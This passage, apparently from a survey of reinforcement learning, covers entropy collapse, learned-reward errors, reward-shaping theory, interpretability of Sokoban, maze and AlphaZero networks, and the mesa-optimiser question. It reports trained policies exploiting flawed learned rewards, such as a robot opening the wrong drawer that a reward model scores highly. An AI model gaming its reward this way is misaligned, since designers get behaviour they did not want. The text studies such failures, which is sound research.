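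Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of entropy collapse by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics with seven billion weights, in two ways. One run used ordinary GRPO, and the other added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its level before training. In the ordinary run, entropy collapsed, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose sharply, then flattened out. In the run with the bonus, accuracy kept rising and ended higher. Since the model and the questions were the same, the ordinary run had missed a better policy that the model could have learned. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison between two preliminary runs, in which a bonus five times as large prevented collapse more effectively and gave better test results.

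It would be convenient if entropy could serve as a gauge of the shortfall, and one formula suggests that it can. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to their training runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the model. On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, and stops at b − a when entropy reaches zero. But Jin and colleagues obtained rising accuracy while entropy stayed near its starting value, so the curve seems to describe training without entropy control rather than a general limit. They also found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied across seven benchmarks, from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions, so low entropy alone is weak evidence of how good a model is.

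Keeping entropy high does not solve the problem either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which the policy becomes so random that noise obscures the learning signal. A popular remedy for entropy collapse loosens the limit on how much one update may raise a token's probability, so that rare but useful tokens can become common. This prevented the collapse, but performance still stalled later.

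The shortfall on the training reward can mislead, as a further result from Jin and colleagues shows. They varied how many times the algorithm updated the weights on each batch of answers. More updates raised the training reward, but average accuracy on new mathematical problems improved by less than 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right fell. The extra optimisation closed part of the gap on the training questions but achieved almost nothing that the designers wanted. Training also made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the difference in confidence between them, so its confidence became a worse guide to where its mistakes were.

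*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that collapse comes before any visible drop in performance, which would make it an early warning. The study trained agents to play the attacker in a simulated computer network. In the largest network, the entropy of a PPO agent fell almost to zero between episodes 19 and 25, while its return was still improving. The return dropped afterwards. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent favoured a single action, connecting to a Git server. The paper describes this as a causal ordering, but its only evidence is the timing, from one PPO setting and about 50 episodes, and some other fault in training could have caused both changes. Testing the causal claim would require keeping entropy high and checking whether the return still dropped, as Jin and colleagues did for accuracy.

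A grid agent that has learned the only shortest path also has an entropy near zero, so low entropy alone doesn't show a failure. It is also unclear whether this failure came from a wrong reward or poor optimisation, because the paper first lists connecting to Git among actions that can inflate the reward without advancing the attack, and later calls it a critical step in the attack. If the first description is right, the agent may have settled on that action partly because the reward was wrong.

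### What two learned rewards computed

To study a learned reward directly, Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards that were already known, using transitions from an expert's play labelled with the true reward. This is much easier than learning from people's behaviour or preferences, which are noisy and often biased, so any errors are probably smaller than those in a practical system.

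Michaud and colleagues first studied an 11 by 11 grid with the goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward network received pictures from before and after a move. The correct rule is to find the goal in the first picture and give a reward if the agent covers it in the second. But when the researchers calculated how much each pixel affected the network's output, almost all the influence came from the second picture. A network that ignores the first picture can't be following the correct rule, because once the agent covers the goal, the second picture no longer shows where the goal was.

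They guessed that the network was instead paying out whenever it could see no goal. In the training data this comes to the same thing, since there is always exactly one goal and it disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. They then tested the guess on pictures made by hand:

- With the goal removed altogether, the network put out almost 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With a goal in both corners and the agent on one of them, it put out almost 0 where the true reward was 1.
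- With many goals on the grid, it put out a large negative number.

So the network gave a constant positive reward, minus a penalty for visible goals. The map of influential pixels suggested what to test, and the network's outputs on handmade images then established this rule.

This reward function was plainly wrong in a new environment with goals in both corners. It output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values otherwise, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. Agents trained on it still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal gave a higher reward than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues describe how adding an object that deletes every goal when touched would expose the error. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to the object and get a true return of zero.

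Their other experiments used Atari games. They blurred parts of the screen, recorded how the predicted reward changed, and found that a reward network for Breakout depended mostly on the ball. The network for Seaquest, a submarine game, depended mostly on the score display. It could predict the reward without reading the digits, because any change in the display meant that the player had just scored. In Breakout the display updates one step too late to predict the reward this way. When they removed the display, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became very noisy.

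They then used PPO to train agents for ten million steps on the true reward or the learned one, and measured all of them on the true reward:

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

In Breakout, PPO trained on the learned reward earned 39 per cent of the return it earned when trained on the true reward. Reward error may not explain all of the difference. The learned reward might favour the right way of playing but be so noisy that PPO learned slowly from it, which would be an optimisation shortfall. Or PPO might have optimised the learned reward well and found a style of play that the reward network overrates. The pixel map doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a network that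 responds to the ball seems correct in either case.

The column for the true reward is another reason for caution. The reward there had no error, yet removing the display still cut returns by 28 per cent in Breakout and 47 per cent in Seaquest. The agents may have been using the display, or the runs may just have varied. We can't tell, because there is only one figure for each condition and no measure of spread.

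An experimenter could narrow this down by scoring both Breakout agents with the learned reward. If the agent trained on the true reward scored higher, PPO must have failed to optimise the learned reward, because a better policy for it existed. If that agent scored lower, the learned reward would be at fault, because it would be giving the worse player the higher score. Both faults can occur together, so finding one would not rule out the other.

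### Differences that leave the best policy alone

The two-goal grid shows that a reward can change a great deal without changing what the agent should do. The best-understood case is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each move's reward for some score Φ of the states. Suppose the grid's designers use it to repair their faulty bonus, and set Φ to minus the distance from the goal. With γ = 0.9, a move from two squares away to one now gets a bonus of 1.1, and the move back gets a bonus of −0.8. From the square beside the goal, stepping back and forth forever is worth 1, and stepping into the goal is worth 2. Without any bonus, the same two choices are worth 0 and 1. Shaping adds 1 to both, so finishing is still better by the same amount.

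This works because the bonuses cancel along any path. Over T moves they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term with γ^T shrinks towards zero as the episode goes on, and the agent has no control over its starting state s_0, so neither affects which policy is best. If episodes can end, Φ must be zero in the final state. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Gleave and colleagues note that any other addition to the reward will change the best policy in some environment.

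Shaping preserves the optimal policy, but an agent that falls short of the optimum may still behave differently with shaping than without it. Designers use shaping because frequent hints can help an agent learn faster. In the two-part split, shaping leaves the reward part at zero and changes the optimisation part. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore produce trained policies of very different quality.

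Gleave and colleagues used these facts to build a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It works in two stages. The first converts each reward to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If someone adds 1 to Φ(s), the reward for the move out of s falls by 1. But so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the change disappears. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

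$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and exact opposites 1. Computing the distance doesn't require training a policy, so poor optimisation can't affect the result.

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a policy that is optimal for one reward loses on the other, and this bound shrinks to zero as the distance does. It covers the reward part of the loss and holds in any environment whose transitions the collection covers adequately. In practice the bound is loose. For rewards of plus or minus 1, it is useful only when the distance is below 1/(8K), where K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the collection does. K is at least 1 and often far larger. A large distance does not guarantee a large loss, since even opposite rewards cause no loss in an environment where actions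 have no effect.

The transitions used for the comparison must be chosen carefully. They must include grids without goals to reveal that the grid network gives reward when goals are missing. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Some of the measured distance may then come from situations that never arise. EPIC's main limitation is that it needs the true reward for comparison, and people learn rewards when they can't write the true one down. Without the true reward, EPIC can only show which learned rewards resemble each other.

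When there is no other reward to compare against, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest simplifying the reward before inspecting it. Their method searches all potential-shaped versions of the reward for the one that is easiest to read, and displays it. They tried two definitions of "easy to read". One favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere, so that a person has only a few transitions to check. The other favours rewards that change little from one moment to the next. Gradient descent adjusts the potential Φ, which is a small network or, on small grids, a table. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so it works regardless of the reward network's internals.

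Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping to simple rewards on 10 by 10 grids, including random scores that made the picture unreadable, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It worked much less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences. On the grids, these rewards stayed noisy and hard to read. On mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, they became much simpler but kept some noise. The method had completely removed shaping from the true mountain-car reward, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise was probably real error in what the network had learned. Simplifying a reward this way separates errors that could affect the best policy from differences that can't. It doesn't show how much harm an error would do, because that depends on whether a policy can find and exploit it.

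### A reward that passes its checks

Robot developers increasingly use learned reward models that score how well a robot is following an instruction from camera images. They commonly check that the reward model scores successes above failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that both checks can pass while the robot learns to perform the right action on the wrong object.

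In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and fine-tuned it with PPO against a published reward model called Robometer. They measured outcomes from the simulator's record of where everything was, which the reward model never saw. They also ran the experiment that the Atari results show is needed, training the same starting policy on the same task with the same algorithm, but using the simulator's exact measure of whether the task was complete as the reward. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

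| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True task completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 ± 4.1 | +1.9 ± 3.7 |

Only the reward differed between runs, so the extra wrong-drawer failures come from the reward and not from PPO. Whether training made the policy worse depends on how much harm the designers think opening the wrong drawer does. If it is no worse than any other failure, the policy improved. If it does about as much harm as opening the right drawer does good, the 10.2-point gain in successes and the 10.9-point rise in wrong-drawer failures roughly cancel out. If it does more harm than that, the policy was better before training. When trained on the true reward, the policy improves unless opening the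 wrong drawer does many times more harm than opening the right one does good.

Robometer passed the accuracy check because most failures are easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, this falls to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. But wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of the failures. In most of the others, the robot made almost no progress, and Robometer scored the success higher more than 90 per cent of the time, which raised the overall figure.

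The success rate rose for a related reason. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far from where it started. Under such a penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each attempt τ by a factor that grows with its reward r:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here π_0 is the starting policy, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is gentle, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 overall, so both were bound to become more common. As a rough illustration, if every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while attempts that got nowhere become less common.

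Stronger optimisation can make the policy succeed less often. This happened in some simplified runs, where the policy concentrated on the very highest scores, among which wrong-drawer attempts were overrepresented. Those runs resemble the case with returns of 100, 20 and 55, since stopping short of the optimum would have given the designers a better result.

Because the rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues could apply it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. They predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent, and in the other two it fell to zero. The rule was right in all nine studies, though in two of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction only after training.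 To fix the reward, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place after each simulated attempt, rendered the images again and scored those with Robometer. The wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the results closely matched those from training on the true reward.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for policies trained in simulation on Robometer and 10 per cent for policies trained on true completion. The evidence covers two simulated tasks, only one of which was repeated on hardware, with one to eight training runs per reward.

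Luo and colleagues found all of this without looking inside the reward model or the policy. They scored the starting policy's own attempts and sorted the failures into types, so someone first had to think of the wrong drawer as a type of failure to count.

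## Small networks taken apart

Luo and colleagues found the wrong-drawer failure without examining how the policy computed its movements. A mechanistic account has to explain that computation. The fullest such account of a reinforcement learning agent so far is probably that of a network that plays Sokoban, a PSPACE-complete game. Researchers have largely worked out what the network learned to do instead of an exhaustive search.

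### A network that plays Sokoban

The puzzles come from a public collection called Boxoban. Each is a 10 by 10 grid with walls round the edge, four boxes and four target squares. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the network discussed here for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using an architecture that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. It has about 1.29 million parameters and receives the level as a picture with one pixel per square. Its core has three layers, each with 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps these numbers from one move to the next and updates them.

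Each update uses *kernels*, small tables of weights, to compute a square's new number from the old numbers in the 3 by 3 patch around it. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. For every move, the network runs its three layers three times, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom one, so the input passes through nine layers of computation before the network acts. A final block of units turns the result into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of value. The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning.

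The network still behaves as if it plans. Its success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points when researchers gave it six "thinking steps", showing it the opening position repeatedly before letting it move. When it had to move immediately in the levels that it solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the other boxes.

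Sometimes the agent also walks in a small loop near the start of a level and returns to where it was without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that most of these loops give it time to think, though an observer who knew the reward function would probably put them down to imperfect optimisation, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. A two-step loop reduces the reward by 0.2 and finishing the level adds 10, so the loop raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

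### Reading the plan with probes

Good rules of thumb might produce the same signs without any plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a separately trained agent of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", and the agent's later moves determine which is correct.

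A probe that read only the 32 numbers one layer held for one square predicted what the agent would later do far better than a similar probe that read the board directly. The network had therefore computed information about its own future behaviour that isn't explicit in the position. When the probes' predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes an obvious route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. With extra thinking time, the arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately.

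To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues also changed it. Each answer k has a vector of probe weights w_k, and they added it to the numbers g that the network held for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of the 200 levels that tested its own route, depending on the layer edited. In another 200 levels, which tested a box's route, the edits succeeded in 56, 73 or 81 per cent of cases, again depending on the layer. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded at most about a third of the time.

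In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, on standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. They succeeded in forcing a box in one chosen direction 49.3 per cent of the time. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when they counted an attempt as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. They used this looser count because the agent seemed to ignore edits that would have got a box permanently stuck.

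### How the network builds a path

Probes show that a plan exists and that it matters, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and found that many single channels already hold the plan, so it can be read without probes. In a "box down" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that a box on that square will move down.

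| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | where a box will go in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | where the agent will go in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. Because the plan sits in known places, the researchers could read the kernels between those places as rules for changing the plan. A simplified version for just two directions gives the idea. Let D be the "box down" number and R the "box right" number for the square in row i and column j, counting rows from the top. At each update the network computes something like

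$$D_{i,j} \leftarrow f\bigl(s\,D_{i,j} + a\,(D_{i-1,j} + D_{i+1,j}) + b\,(R_{i,j-1} + R_{i+1,j}) - c\,R_{i,j} + e_{i,j}\bigr)$$

where f keeps the result within a fixed range and s carries over part of the old value. The real network spreads this over several channels and multiplies some of the terms together.

The last term, e, comes from the picture. It is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls, so the plan begins as a few short stubs.

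The terms with *a* extend a path in a straight line. If a box will go down from the square above, it will arrive here and can continue down, so the path extends forward from the box. If a box has to go down from the square below, a push down from here will get it there, so the path extends backward from the target. The terms with *b* do the same for turns, but they are weaker, so a path turns only when it can't continue straight.

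The same kernels also erase paths. When a path runs into a wall, the value there becomes negative, and the kernels spread negative values along the path as they do positive ones. This erases the dead end from its tip backwards until another route can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20 by 20 level, where a path growing back from the target went straight on at a junction and ended at a wall. The negative values spread back to the junction, and a path along the other branch grew until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the planned path continued through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels. It prevented the erasure 85.1 per cent of the time in channels that hold distant moves and 48.9 per cent of the time in channels that hold imminent ones.

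The term with c makes directions compete. If "down" and "right" are both active on a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one soon dominates. On a level with two equally good routes, one became dominant within two moves. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Competition would be a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this problem by storing moves more than about ten steps away in long-term channels, which don't compete. After the first box has passed, the network transfers the later move to a short-term channel.

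To act, the network copies the box's path into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Other channels extract the direction on the agent's square and copy it to every square, where the final block reads it. After the move, the new image cancels the part of the plan the agent just carried out.

### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels store the plan by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Group size doesn't explain the difference, since doing this to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

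However, the test measures only memory. The 37 include the next-action channels, which the network recomputes at every step and can't act without. A small drop therefore means a group stores little between moves, but the network could still need that group within a move.

The researchers tested the labels more directly by editing channels according to their labels, over 10,000 moves, and counting how often they could make the agent take a different action. They succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent for the 2024 probe. With the agent-movement channels they succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the 2024 probe. The rate was lower than for the box channels partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. With the next-action channels they succeeded about 99 per cent of the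 time. They concluded that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The most demanding test was repairing a failure on large boards. In 2024 the team had run the network on boards larger than any it had trained on, replacing the final block, which accepts only 10 by 10 boards, with a small probe. They then tried simple levels made of one long zig-zag corridor. The network solved these up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it ran. More time didn't help because the values that the kernels pass along a path fade with distance, and the training boards never required them to spread far.

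The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that maintain the plan by a constant, without retraining the network. The main text of the paper gives 1.4 as the factor that solved a 40 by 40 level, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is the safer figure. The same change solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25. Multiplying all the weights worked less well, which suggests that the researchers had identified the right kernels. They had found the failure by testing the network on bigger levels, and examining its internals then showed them the cause and led to a partial fix.

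The algorithm seems to recur across training runs. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. The clean kernel patterns are averages, however, and most individual kernels are shifted by a square or have extra squares.

### What the account leaves out

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but the erasure test included them only in a group with 16 others, so it can't show how much they matter by themselves.

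Two gaps in the explanation of the agent's behaviour are more serious. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change which plan the agent chooses, in ways that don't match the best solution and that the account doesn't explain. Both look like the irregular mistakes that the second claim is about.

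The network solves 99.3 per cent of levels from the ordinary set, 76.6 per cent from the medium set and 42.8 per cent from the hard set. The harder sets consist of levels that earlier networks failed to solve, and a few such levels also appear in the ordinary set. An average over ordinary levels therefore hides a kind of puzzle that the network fails more than half the time. An auditor can't predict which of those puzzles it will fail just from knowing how it finds a path for one box. In many of them, the order in which it moves the boxes probably matters as much as the paths.

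### Short paths win because they connect first

One finding is directly relevant to imperfect optimisation. Training gave a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so a network that represented its objective faithfully would assign lower values to longer paths. But the values in this network's path channels don't reflect path length at all. The network still usually chooses short paths because paths grow by about one square per update, so a short path connects its box to its target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives.

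If that is right, the network should choose a longer path over a shorter one whenever the longer path has a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving two squares out of each. Both paths then reached the target, but the longer one had stronger values there because the straight-line kernels had extended it. The network chose the 13-square route and deleted the other. When the researchers left three squares out of the long path and two out of the short one, the network chose the short one.

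Someone who only watched the agent would see it take short routes and conclude that it had learned to prefer them. The scores would provide little evidence against this, because six unnecessary pushes reduce the reward by only 0.6, compared with 10 for finishing, and on most levels the first path to connect is also the shortest. When the rule picks a longer route on an ordinary level, the wasted steps are an optimisation shortfall. The rule is closer to misgeneralisation where the training levels never distinguished the first path to connect from the shortest, since choosing either earned the same reward.

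So inspecting the network revealed a mild difference between the training reward and the agent's way of choosing, which scores alone would probably have missed. The researchers had to tamper with the network's memory to bring it out, but it might also appear in normal play. Straight-line kernels are stronger than turning ones, so the agent might choose a slightly longer straight route over a short one with many bends. A tester could build levels that offer this choice and count the wasted steps.

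The network may well have information about length that it doesn't use here. Taufeeque and colleagues think its value estimate works by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would lower the estimate for long plans without affecting the competition between paths.

### Whether the network is a learned optimiser

In 2019 Hubinger and others introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* for an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They worried that those goals could differ from the training objective. No examples existed at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network is one. It builds candidate paths, drops those that hit obstacles, keeps the strongest and acts on it. They compare the values in the path channels to a learned value function, which they point out differs from the training reward because it ignores path length.

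Much of the same team had reached a different conclusion in 2024. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They found no representation of a plan's value. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

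The later work partly resolves that doubt by showing several paths competing at once. It is still unclear whether the strength of a path counts as an evaluation. Strength reflects whether the path is blocked, which is information about consequences. But it also rises when the path is straight and when it connects early, and neither is an estimate of return. Bush and colleagues use a looser test, on which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the result. The network clearly meets that test. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that it is an optimiser with an objective of its own.

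The Sokoban agent fits Turner's argument about reward. Model-free training produced machinery for getting boxes onto targets, and the step penalty shaped that machinery without appearing in the values the agent uses to choose between paths. A natural next test would be to give the machinery a different goal. This is much easier in a maze than in Sokoban, where *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research, notes that it is infeasible.

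### A maze network with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 region. Its failure was already known, so Mini and colleagues wanted to find out what it was pursuing instead.

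Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region, looking at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent went on to reach the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to seek the corner. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk. They concluded that the network has at least two goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

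They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network and found, by eye, eleven channels out of 128 that track the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their values with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with something else that nobody has identified.

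Setting a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, often sent the agent to a place with no cheese. But targets far from the route to the top right corner were hard to reach. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The researchers also found directions in the network's activity that correspond to each goal. Subtracting the cheese direction made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corner direction made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. This account of the network doesn't predict that asymmetry, so it doesn't cover the whole mechanism.

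The maze study locates one input to the agent's decision but doesn't explain how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, the step that produces the failure. The statistical model is still the best available predictor of when the agent will go to the wrong place, and fitting it requires only recordings of the agent's behaviour.

### Labour and scale

The Sokoban work contradicts a strong form of the first claim, that a capable agent's policy must be beyond human understanding. But several features made this network unusually easy to understand. The architecture keeps information about each square in a fixed place, so a plan looks like a map. The network's useful concepts, such as pushing a box left, were already familiar to people. Even so, explaining it took years of work on one architecture, with people labelling channels one at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that another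 architecture might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the language model in the entropy experiments, has more than 5,000 times as many weights as the Sokoban network.

Problems already appear in a modestly harder case. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game of survival, fighting and crafting. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but so did probes that read only its observations, because the situation usually makes the next sensible action obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors failed, but it worked to retrain a copy of the agent on a new goal and transplant between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original. The write-up interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals. If so, the agent may have had no general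 plan to find, and the result is weaker evidence about the limits of probes than it first seems.

Language models might do some of this work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two models each translated into Python code a small network that plays Breakout, working from its weights without running it. Their translations of three other networks matched the originals in every game state tested, including the originals' mistakes. An auditor looking for rare failures would need that precision. But language models had written those networks directly to carry out a strategy, and the two that played well used only 4 and 6 per cent of their weights. A network trained with PPO used nearly all of its weights, so success on the directly written networks is weak evidence that a model could translate a trained policy.

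## Superhuman game players, read in part

If agents become harder to understand as they become more capable, those that play better than any person should be the hardest to understand. The best known of these is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi. It learned entirely from games it played against itself.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. Given a chess position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to choose which continuations to explore, then plays the move it has explored most. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's choices and its estimate matches the result of the game. AlphaZero needs both parts to be superhuman. People already understand the search procedure, so researchers have concentrated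 on the network.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They needed concepts that a computer could score in any position. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, supplied functions for concepts such as king safety, mobility and threats, and the researchers wrote 116 more for features such as forks and pins. For each concept, they trained probes on all 20 layers of the network's main body, at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

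Each probe predicts a concept's score c as a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured accuracy by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

where ĉ is the prediction and c̄ the average score. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0.

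Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its concepts, could be predicted with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Reaching this accuracy took 64,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy was very low until about step 16,000 and levelled off at about step 128,000. Many other concepts began to appear at around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results.

Probe accuracy also varied by layer. Accuracy for checks and possible queen captures rose over the first few layers. Each layer combines only neighbouring squares, so a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to work out. Accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead. The difference in piece counts was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later. Later layers may have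 used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's estimate of who would win from human concepts alone. The weights for the pieces settled near the values beginners learn. Material began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions of the network before he saw these measurements. He thought the version from step 32,000 evaluated material much better than the one from step 16,000, and that the main advance by step 64,000 was in king safety.

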